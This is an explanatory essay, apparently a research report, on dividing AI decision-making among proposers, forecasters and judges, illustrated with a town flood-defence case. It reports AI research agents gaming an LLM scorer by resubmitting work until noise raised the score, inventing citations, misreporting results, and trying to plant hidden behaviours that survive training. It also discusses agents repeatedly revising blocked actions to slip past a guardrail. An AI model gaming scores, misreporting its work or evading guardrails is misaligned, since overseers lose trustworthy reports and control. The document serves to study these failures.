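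Informal reruns of other automated safety research suggest that both good strategies and failures can recur. In one task, agents tried to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The original group and a second group both concluded that the official test was too easy, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies. In another task, agents had to write a blog post for a language model to score. In two runs with different Claude models, the agents ended up resubmitting the same work until random variation in the scoring gave them a better result. Agents in both runs had also chosen the same unusual statistic as their main evidence, although nobody had suggested it. Each task was rerun only once, so this is weak evidence about how often such convergence happens.

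### Open questions and the original authors' verdict

No benchmark can settle whether a new research idea is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about finding a way to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model expects. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit.

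The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help. Their early hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests, mostly on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second project, the agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no signal inside the model could help, which one author called "a huge leap".

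A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so self-preference does not explain these failures well. The reviewer was too mild, though, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the most serious faults among many minor ones. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the experiments. A judge that identifies a bad option is therefore of limited use if the proposer can't produce a better one.

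The reviews may also look more accurate than they are. Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewing agent recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both research agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found real data, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. Models from two companies failed in similar ways, but two questions and one rerun are too few to show how common this is. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

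### When a model also reviews the paper

Some automated systems rely on a model's review to decide which projects go ahead. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produced 166 papers about AI without human intervention during the work. One agent accepts, rejects or sends back each proposal, and another reviews the plans for the experiments. If a proposal keeps failing, the system uses the best available draft. Before a paper is finished, automated checks compare its numbers with the recorded results and look for overstated claims.

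Volunteer reviewers, who had access to the code, logs and raw results, then assessed 140 of the papers. Their average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. They rated the presentation higher than the soundness or the contribution. In 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%), all of which had passed the system's own checks, at least one reviewer reported an integrity problem, such as invented citations or unverifiable results.

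AI reviewers can form a much better impression of research when they see only the paper than when they can also check the code and logs. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers and submitted them to an AI reviewer that sees only the manuscript. The same three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and people inspected the full records.

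| Agent that wrote the papers | AI score, manuscript only | Change in score with code and logs | Papers whose results did not match the records | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about the same as an average human submission to a leading conference (5.42). But Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. The manuscript-only reviewer also rated Claude Code above Codex, although Claude Code's papers were about six times as likely to report results that did not match the records. Among human papers, it scored those the conference had accepted only 0.25 points higher than those it had rejected, while the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52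 points.

The change of reviewer, as well as the extra evidence, could have lowered the scores. Luo and colleagues tested the value of the evidence more directly by having a language model look for hidden faults in automated research. The model was 51% accurate when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% accurate when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same research.

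Some of these faults are hard to find in a paper because they occur before the writing starts. Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used only part of the data or created artificial data without saying so. To test how the systems choose which experiment to report, they gave each one five completed experiments and swapped the final test scores, so that the experiment with the best development results had the worst test score. Both systems favoured high test scores even when the development results were poor. Choosing an experiment by its test score and then reporting that score makes the published result subject to the optimizer's curse.

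Access to the records helps only if the reviewer checks what each number refers to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the agent's files therefore accepts almost all of them. A stricter program traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe. It was usually right when it approved a claim, but it failed to confirm many valid ones. On a sample of the papers, a second model judge ranked the agents' developers in the same order as the official one but passed twice as many papers.

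## Do people supply the missing independence?

People can add independence to a decision by having someone other than the proposer make the forecast, or by judging the finished plan themselves. Governments have tried the first approach with their budgets for decades. Researchers have tested the second mostly with doctors and nurses who use AI advice.

### Governments that forecast their own budgets

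In many countries, the government that proposes a budget also forecasts the revenue that will pay for it. An optimistic forecast lets the government avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so for years further ahead.

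| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Economic growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Three-year budget forecasts for the United States and the United Kingdom were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about as much as their actual deficits. In effect, both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear. Some of the gap may not be forecasting error, because a budget can state what a government hopes to achieve, and spending can later exceed the plan.

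Rules that limit deficits did not make the forecasts less biased. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact caps a country's deficit at 3% of GDP. Among countries under the pact, two-year budget forecasts were more optimistic by about 0.5% of GDP for each percentage point that output was above trend, roughly twice the figure for the whole sample. Frankel's follow-up, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, adds that every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above the cap forecast that they would return below it. A government that makes its own forecast can appear to comply by changing the forecast, much as a model that grades itself can raise its score without improving its work.

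### What changed when someone else made the forecast

Chile's budget rule is based on the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if the economy and the price of copper were at their long-run trends. A government that estimated those trends itself could call any deficit temporary. Under institutions created in 2000, two panels of experts make the estimates instead, while elected politicians still decide on taxes and spending.

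Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts erred towards pessimism. One year ahead, they were too low by 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance and by 0.8 points for growth, and they did not become more optimistic in booms. He credits the panels, but most of the forecasts predate them, and his averages cover 1977 to 2009 without separating the years before and after the reform. *Authorities’ fiscal forecasts in Latin America are they optimistic?* found no general optimism about budget balances in six economies between 2000 and 2018, which makes it harder to credit the panels for Chile's record.

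That record has since got worse. According to Torres (2026), Chile missed its structural target by 0.6% of GDP in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, after beating it by 4.4% in 2022. A government can miss its target even when its forecasts are right, but in 2024 revenue was also 1.3% of GDP below the budget's forecast, according to the *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025) by the country's fiscal watchdog, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo. The shortfall came mainly from ordinary taxes and lithium. The finance ministry's own budget office had made the revenue forecast.

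According to a footnote in its *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026), the watchdog, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, checks how the ministry calculates the structural balance but does not assess its methods for forecasting revenue, and takes some unpublished data as given. The watchdog still warned from early 2024 that the government might miss its target, but the government did not cut spending enough. Independent experts can therefore correctly identify a danger without preventing it if the party that decides is free to ignore them.

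The United Kingdom went further in 2010 and gave the whole official forecast to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). In March 2023, the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £85 billion in the financial year 2024–25. A year later, it forecast £87 billion. The government borrowed £152 billion, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Each forecast was too low by 2.0% of GDP. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) calculates that the average error over the past 40 years, for most of which the Treasury made the forecasts, was 1.8%.

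One bad year is a poor test of the OBR, and part of the gap was not its mistake. It has to assume that the government will follow its stated policy, but a new budget in autumn 2024 raised spending substantially. The rest of the gap came largely from inflation and interest rates that stayed higher than expected. Financial markets had also expected lower rates, so a forecaster with no political motive could easily have made the same error.

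Comparisons over a longer period depend on how one treats the pandemic. A government answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, describes the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing as typically more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. A 2023 OBR working paper reports that the pandemic has now made the OBR's average errors larger than the Treasury's at every horizon. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) also notes that it has tended to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing.

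Evidence from many countries is more favourable. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. These countries set up independent fiscal institutions at different times, so the study could compare how forecast errors changed in countries with a working institution and in countries without one. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of an institution starting work, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four or five.

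This design is better than a before-and-after comparison in one country, but governments choose when to create a watchdog and may reform their budgets in other ways at the same time. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues add in *Independent Fiscal Councils* that many of these bodies are new and differ widely, and they call their own evidence tentative.

Metz and colleagues attribute the improvement to reputation: they think governments forecast more carefully when someone keeps checking their work. Such scrutiny suits a forecaster who knows better but has a motive to be optimistic. The town's flood adviser has no electoral motive to be optimistic, and it will not learn what pumps cost to maintain from scrutiny alone.

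An independent forecaster may also have to rely on the party it is meant to check. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that deficit forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD suffered to some extent from the same problems as governments' own. Their explanation is that governments know things about their finances that outsiders don't, and when the agencies' staff try to extract this information from a government's forecast, they can absorb its political bias too.

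### Promoters and the record of similar projects

People who want a project approved often forecast its cost themselves. Chile's finance ministry estimated that a 2024 law against tax evasion would raise 0.73% of GDP in 2026. The ministry's budget office has since cut the estimate to 0.12%, after Chile's autonomous fiscal council (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo) recommended the correction.

The best-known evidence on building projects comes from a 2002 study by Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues Holm and Buhl. They examined 258 transport projects, such as railways, bridges and roads. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. The researchers concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval.

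Some of the overrun could be due to the optimizer's curse rather than dishonesty. A project is more likely to win approval if its cost estimate happens to be too low, so even honest forecasters would have seen overruns, though perhaps smaller and less frequent ones.

Flyvbjerg's remedy works against both causes. Instead of adding up the expected costs of a project's parts, the forecaster starts from how similar projects turned out:

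1. Find a group of finished projects of the same kind.
2. Record what each one cost, or by how much it exceeded its forecast.
3. Place the new project within that range, and move away from the middle only for a good reason.

Suppose the council finds nine towns that have run pump schemes for at least ten years. Their yearly upkeep ranges from 190,000 to 450,000, with a median of 290,000. Over thirty years, the median comes to 8.7 million, which raises the total for the pump scheme to 18.7 million and makes the embankment, at 17 million, the cheaper option. The council can work this out without finding the flaw in the adviser's reasoning or understanding pumps. If it were especially worried about running short of money, it could budget for upkeep nearer the top of the range.

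The method depends on which projects count as similar. Someone who favours pumps could argue that the new model is unlike the old ones, or include schemes too recent to have needed repairs. If the council asks the adviser to choose the nine towns, the adviser's belief that pumps are cheap may influence the choice. The records may also be of little use for judging an unusual idea such as flooding the farmland upstream.

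### Judging with the advice in view

Many organisations have a person make the final decision, hoping they will notice what the system missed. People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten people's votes are equivalent to between four and six independent votes, but those people had not seen a model's answer first. People who have seen one may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which researchers first described in aviation.

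Medical images are useful for measuring how independently people judge an AI's suggestions, because experts can establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

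That experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, whereas *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared wrong advice with none. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI tool's findings and once without. The last two columns of the table cover scans on which the tool had reported an aneurysm that was not there.

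| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Scans rated unremarkable, no advice | Scans rated unremarkable, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in both studies, but only partly in the mammogram study, where even the most experienced got fewer than half of the images right when the advice was wrong. Some of that drop in accuracy came from losing good advice rather than from being misled, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The aneurysm study can, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings.

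Other clinicians have resisted bad advice better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers thirteen studies that examined right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but people agreed with it less often than with right advice, and experts and confident people were less likely to follow it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* mentions a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. In its own pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. A council that is sceptical of its AI adviser may therefore still follow the advice.

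A simple warning about AI error can help somewhat. In the experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images of dark and light cells with an AI's recommendations. On the images where the AI misled them, people told nothing about its accuracy erred 29% of the time. The rate was 20% for people told that the AI was "80% correct" and 13% for people told that it was "20% wrong", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. The warning did not affect people's performance when the AI was right.

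### Whose answer comes first

Advice can make people more accurate and still make them worse at catching the adviser's mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people recorded a diagnosis from X-ray images and could revise it after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6.

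If the AI is right with probability a, the average effect on accuracy is

13.4 · a − 4.8 · (1 − a)

This is positive whenever a is above 26%, or above 42% with the students' figures, assuming people would react the same way to a less accurate AI. By this measure, nearly any useful AI is worth consulting. But someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors can help only when the AI is wrong, and in those cases the feedback made people less accurate.

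A simple model shows how the pull creates correlation. Suppose a councillor and the adviser estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and equally spread out. The councillor then moves a share w of the way towards the adviser's figure. The correlation between the councillor's new error and the adviser's is

w / √( w² + (1 − w)² )

If a councillor moves their estimate a fifth of the way toward the AI's, the correlation between the two is 0.24, and moving halfway raises it to 0.71. Moving halfway is best for accuracy because it averages two independent estimates, but it makes the councillor's estimate much less useful as a check on the AI's.

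In the flood case, suppose a councillor who once ran a waterworks would estimate pump upkeep at 250,000 a year. The pump scheme would then cost 17.5 million, half a million more than the embankment. If the councillor sees the adviser's estimate of 50,000 first and settles on 150,000, the pump scheme costs 14.5 million and the council chooses pumps. If the councillor had written down 250,000 before opening the report, the council would have seen two estimates that differed by a factor of five and had good reason to look for maintenance records.

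Writing down an answer before seeing the advice helps because it preserves the original answer, but only if the council treats that answer as separate evidence. People can still change their answers afterwards, as the X-ray readers did. If the councillor switches to 150,000 and reports only that figure, writing down the first answer has made little difference. The X-ray readers lost far less accuracy to wrong advice than the radiologists reading mammograms did, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap came from recording an answer first.

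People can also share a system's errors without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians diagnosed simulated patients while an AI generated suggestions that only some of the physicians saw. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who hadn't seen it still gave a matching diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%), compared with 29 of 51 (56.9%) for those who had.

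The difference of 16.5 points could be due to chance. The 40.4% is more informative because influence can't explain it. Misleading symptoms probably led the physicians and the AI to the same mistake independently. Asking these physicians to commit to an answer before seeing the advice would have removed at most the 16.5 points and left the rest. For the council, the equivalent would be a councillor who has read the pump brochures that shaped the adviser's beliefs.

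### The facts and options on the table

People usually judge an AI's plan from material the AI supplied, so a councillor can compare the adviser's five schemes without error and still choose pumps. The agencies that had to forecast deficits from governments' own information were in the same position. By contrast, the volunteers who found integrity problems in AI-written papers had access to the code, logs and raw results.

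The adviser's explanation may add to the problem. If the council asks why upkeep is only 50,000, the adviser can write a confident page about sealed bearings and yearly inspections that looks like research but contains no measurements. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident wording makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

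People who get the facts right may still follow the AI when deciding what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors categorised breast images and then recommended what to do next, with an AI's risk estimate in view. When the estimate was wrong, the trainees' recommendations still followed it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. The opposite, a wrong category with the right recommendation, happened in 4.3%. A councillor might likewise doubt the upkeep figure but still vote for the pumps because the report recommends them.

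How far the council can judge independently differs from question to question. Suppose the embankment would take over a riverside park.

| Question | What the council has of its own | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much would losing the park matter? | Its residents' views | An accurate map of what would go |
| Would the farmers upstream accept flooding? | It can ask them | Someone to propose the scheme |
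| How high does the river rise? | Some local records and memories | Estimates for floods rarer than any on record |
| How often do pumps fail, and what does upkeep cost? | Very little | Records from towns that run pumps |

No forecaster knows better than the residents what the park is worth to them. The council can settle that question before it reads the report, so that the adviser's framing doesn't influence the answer. Asking more councillors won't help with the last question if none of them has run a pump station, because they will either adopt the adviser's figure or guess.

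The questions also depend on each other. On the adviser's figures, pumps are 5.5 million cheaper than the embankment, so the council would choose them even if nobody cared about the park. On the true figures, the embankment is 2 million cheaper, so the choice would depend on whether residents value the park at more than 2 million, which is the question the council is best placed to answer.

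## How could the three jobs be divided, and what are the objections?

Acting on a problem requires an aim, an understanding of the situation, a plan and the means to carry it out, and these can come from different sources. A driver using a navigation app chooses the destination and steers, while the app forecasts traffic and plans the route. Several designs for AI systems also divide the work, but in different ways.

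### Many proposers and many critics

Drexler published the open agency model in 2023 as an alternative to a single AI agent that makes and carries out its own plans. People state a goal, and AI models propose many different plans, most of which go unused. Critics that work independently of each other help compare the plans and select one. Other AI systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, and independent monitoring guides any changes to the plan. The parties exchange written plans, and Drexler suggests that a poor explanation is a good reason to reject a plan.

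The idea goes back to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes AI software for engineers that repeats a loop of "formulating, simulating, and scoring" designs. These steps are the jobs of proposer, forecaster and judge. Drexler expects people to keep the final say on major decisions, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He recommends comparing options by Pareto criteria, which rule out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

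Even this cautious rule depends on the forecasts. Suppose the council cares about cost and about keeping the riverside park. The adviser forecasts that the pumps would cost 11.5 million and spare the park, while the embankment would cost 17 million and take it over, so the rule would remove the embankment before any councillor saw it. If the adviser had given the pumps' true cost of 19 million, neither option would have been better on both counts, and the council would have seen both.

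Drexler stresses that his model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so a single language model could fill every proposer and critic role. Whether the critics would then catch the proposers' errors depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Even Kohli's nine judges from seven developers were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

The 2023 essay also doesn't make forecasting a separate job. The models that write the plans rely on what they have learned about the world, and the critics make their own predictions as they evaluate. One critic might mark a pump scheme down because it judges the upkeep figure unreliable, and another because it treats the noise as a serious drawback. The council would see two low marks but wouldn't learn that one of them concerned a fact it could check.

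### Voting on values and betting on forecasts

Futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed, separates forecasts from values completely. Its slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In the flood case, it could work like this:

1. Residents vote on a measure of success, such as the total cost of flood defence and flood damage over ten years.
2. For each proposed scheme, a market opens in which people bet on what this total will be if the town builds the scheme.
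3. The town builds the scheme with the lowest predicted total.
4. Bets on the other schemes are off, and everyone who made them gets their money back.
5. Ten years later, the actual total determines who wins the remaining bets.

The council doesn't have to know who understands pumps, because anyone who has run a pump station can profit by betting against a forecast that is too low, and the bet moves the price. But if no trader knows what upkeep costs, the price will contain the same error as the adviser's report.

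The main objection is that traders predict what will happen *if* the town builds a scheme, which can differ from what the scheme *causes*. Suppose the council can overrule the market, and traders expect the council to choose the embankment only if an unpublished survey shows that severe floods are likely.

| Survey result | Total with embankment | Total with pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Mild floods | 20 million | 25 million |
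| Severe floods | 30 million | 50 million |

The embankment is cheaper in both cases, but traders associate it with severe floods and the pumps with mild ones. They therefore price the embankment at 30 million and the pumps at 25 million, which wrongly makes the pumps look like the better scheme.

The council could remove this bias by publishing the survey before trading ends, so that traders know everything the council knows. It could also make some decisions by lottery and let only the bets on those decisions stand, since a lottery has no connection with the survey. That is more practical for a government with hundreds of small decisions than for a town with one flood defence to build.

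### A forecaster that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and another part answers questions by working out probabilities from those theories.

One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit set by people. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. Before permitting it, the surrounding software compares the predicted consequences with safety thresholds that people set in advance.

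Considering several theories protects against overconfidence. Suppose the town's data fit two theories about pumps. The first, with a probability of 60%, is that the pumps need little upkeep and have a 2% chance of failing in a major flood. The second is that they need far more upkeep than the town has budgeted for and have a 40% chance of failing. A forecaster that used only the likelier theory would report a risk of 2%. Weighing both gives

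0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 40% = 17.2%

If the council tolerates a risk of up to 5%, the first forecast allows the pumps and the second rules them out. This works only if a person or system has come up with the second theory.

Bengio and colleagues also want to stop the forecaster from influencing the events it forecasts. A prediction about an election, for example, can change the result. They suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. They add that a second instance of the Scientist AI could withhold a prediction if releasing it would influence the world in an unethical way. But the second instance would share the first one's factual errors.

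A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), makes a formal argument for the safety of the forecasting part. The predictor is trained on statements accompanied by information about their context, so it could treat a sentence from a pump brochure as the manufacturer's claim rather than as a fact about pumps. This might weaken one source of shared error. The argument concerns goals that might arise inside the predictor, and the paper acknowledges that someone could still use the predictor as part of an agent.

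In that case, an agent that can keep revising a blocked action may eventually get a harmful version past the guardrail. Suppose each version has a 5% chance of getting through because the forecaster underestimates its risk. If the agent tries 20 versions and the forecaster's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, so a guardrail should limit how often an agent can revise a blocked action.

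### A model of the world that people can inspect

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) makes the forecaster a formal model that people can read. AI systems build the model from scientific data, and people review their work. Other AI systems help people express their wishes in the same formal language. A planner then searches for a policy that, according to the model, would do well by those wishes. A further calculation balances the interests of the groups involved, and people review the policy and decide whether to use it.

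Because the model is separate from the planner, a waterworks engineer could find the entry for pump upkeep and correct it without changing anything else. Some of the AI systems would also look for events that the model allows but that people would find very surprising, such as a pump station running for thirty years without a new part. This could expose a blind spot that the planner shares with the model, if someone who sees the example knows enough to be surprised.

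The model can also cover a range of possibilities instead of a single figure, but a proof about a plan is still only as good as the model it refers to. If the model covers upkeep costs from 50,000 to 450,000 a year, the pump scheme costs between 11.5 million and 23.5 million over thirty years. If the council requires a guarantee that the total will stay below 18 million, the embankment passes at 17 million and the pumps fail. But if the range is only 40,000 to 60,000, the pumps pass too, with a maximum of 11.8 million.

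A commenter who summarized the plan under davidad's post added that a system capable of finding such a policy also makes the proof less reliable. A powerful search may find policies that pass because of a flaw in the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in its simulated game. Another commenter found the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with much simpler simulated worlds, where people could also test whether futarchy works.

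In March 2024, davidad added a note in which he called the draft largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, his later research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. He still regards that programme as an open agency architecture.

| Design | Who proposes | Who forecasts | Who judges | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency model | Several AI models | Nobody separately | Independent critics and people | Written plans and evaluations |
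| Futarchy | Anyone | Traders | A fixed rule, using a measure that voters chose | Market prices |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | An AI agent | The Scientist AI | Risk limits that people set | Probabilities of harm |
| Open agency architecture | A planner | A formal model of the world | Formal preferences, then human review | Policies and proofs about them |

### A divided procedure for the flood defence

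The council could borrow from all four designs. It would need a clerk to pass documents between the parties, and an auditor to score the forecasts later. The table lists the parties in the order they would work and shows what each would see.

| Party | Sees | Does not see | Hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Residents' views | Any scheme | Its aims, and what the park is worth to the town |
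| Two proposers | The aims, maps and budget | Each other's lists | Descriptions of schemes |
| Two forecasters | The descriptions, and records from other towns | Who proposed what, the proposers' own figures, and each other's forecasts | The same set of forecasts for every scheme |
| Council, as judge | All the forecasts | The proposers' recommendations | Its choice |
| Reserve forecaster | The chosen scheme, and the records | The earlier forecasts | A new estimate for the budget |
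| Auditor | All the forecasts and the outcomes | Nothing withheld | Scores |

The adviser is one of the proposers, and its list again contains four pump schemes and the embankment. The other proposer, a different model told to avoid pumps, suggests flooding the farmland upstream. The clerk combines the lists and removes phrases such as "low-maintenance" from the descriptions because they imply forecasts.

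The forecasters are a third model and an engineer who has the records of nine towns with pump schemes. Each predicts the building cost, the yearly upkeep and the chance of failure in a major flood. The clerk dates and files both sets of forecasts before anyone else sees them. A forecaster may submit a correction later, but the original stays on file and still counts towards the score.

Suppose both forecasters put the embankment at 17 million and the upstream scheme at 13 million, but disagree about pump upkeep. The model predicts 60,000 a year, which brings the pumps' total cost to 11.8 million, and the engineer predicts 290,000, which brings it to 18.7 million. The pumps are therefore cheapest on the model's forecasts, and the upstream scheme is cheapest on the engineer's. The council has agreed in advance to investigate the figure responsible whenever the forecasts lead to different choices,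 before it decides. It checks the towns' records itself, finds that the engineer is right and chooses the upstream scheme.

Averaging the two forecasts would have been quicker but could have hidden the problem. The average for the pumps is 15.25 million. If the second proposer had not suggested the upstream scheme, the pumps would have been chosen over the embankment based on this average, although they actually cost more.

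The reserve forecaster then estimates the cost of the upstream scheme. This estimate was not used to choose the scheme, so it should be less affected by the optimizer's curse.

To score the forecasts, the auditor needs outcomes that the town will observe whichever scheme it builds. For example, the council could ask each forecaster for the probability that a neighbouring town's pump upkeep will exceed 150,000 next year. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the model's forecast is 5%, the engineer's is 90% and upkeep comes to 310,000, the model scores 0.9025 and the engineer 0.01.

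This rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the score it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. The auditor would need many questions to measure a forecaster's skill. The auditor should also record when both forecasters are wrong in the same direction, because their errors may be correlated even if each has a good record.

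Some forecasts make themselves come true. If the town built pumps and set its maintenance budget to match an upkeep forecast of 50,000 a year, it would spend exactly that amount. The forecast would get a perfect score while the pumps fell apart. The auditor should therefore score predictions about the condition of the pumps as well as the spending, or use towns whose budgets did not depend on the forecast.

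The procedure still fails if both forecasters predict 60,000, because the council then has no disagreement to investigate.

### Can a proposer avoid forecasting?

A proposer has to do some forecasting, because it can't tell promising options from useless ones without some idea of their consequences. The adviser left the upstream scheme off its list because it had already concluded that pumps would be cheap. A proposer would still make private forecasts like this one even if another party made the official forecast.

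For factual errors, however, partial separation is enough. The judge needs a forecast whose errors differ from the proposer's, and the list of options needs more than one source. One proposer can still underestimate the cost of pumps, as long as another suggests something else and the judge doesn't rely on either one's figures.

Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, raised a broader objection to dividing AI systems in 2022, before Drexler published the open agency model. He wrote it as a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler who wants to split AI into separate services, and warned that his characters might misrepresent the real people. He expects such a split to fail because either the services will lack the core of intelligence and achieve too little, or one of them will be so capable that it brings back the whole problem of making a powerful AI system pursue the right goals.

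In his 2023 essay, Drexler replies to the first possibility by allowing a highly capable model in any role. For the second, he proposes giving each system a limited task and having others watch the results, which helps only if the watchers can recognise a bad plan. Soares is concerned with AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. A proposer that is merely wrong about pumps is an easier case, because it has no reason to resist correction.

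Soares also doubts that anyone knows how to keep an AI system truthful as it becomes far more capable. He was discussing another proposal, but the doubt applies to any design that depends on an honest forecaster. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* responds that, under its training method, the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. Soares would presumably ask whether this still holds after a sudden jump in ability.

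### Speed and competition

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems which only advise people will lose out to systems that act on their own. The essay does not compare divided systems with undivided ones, but its economic argument applies to any design that puts a person or an extra step between a plan and its execution. If human review takes half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed.

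Chess shows how a human judge can become less useful. At first, players who teamed up with chess programs chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mainly chose between moves the program suggested. According to the essay, by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by the humans' own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Speed matters much less for a flood defence. If the project takes four years and the council spends two months on forecasts and judgment, cutting out both would save about 4% of the time. Drexler similarly expects competition to favour AI control where fractions of a second count, as in missile defence or financial trading, but sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions. Chess also differs from flood defence because a program can play millions of games and learn from every result.

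*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that agents will become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can also do whatever an adviser can by limiting itself to advice, so the best agent should never be worse than the best adviser. But here the essay assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when action doesn't help, and rare floods don't provide enough. A divided system can also run experiments. For example, a forecaster could ask the town to install one pump and measure its upkeep.

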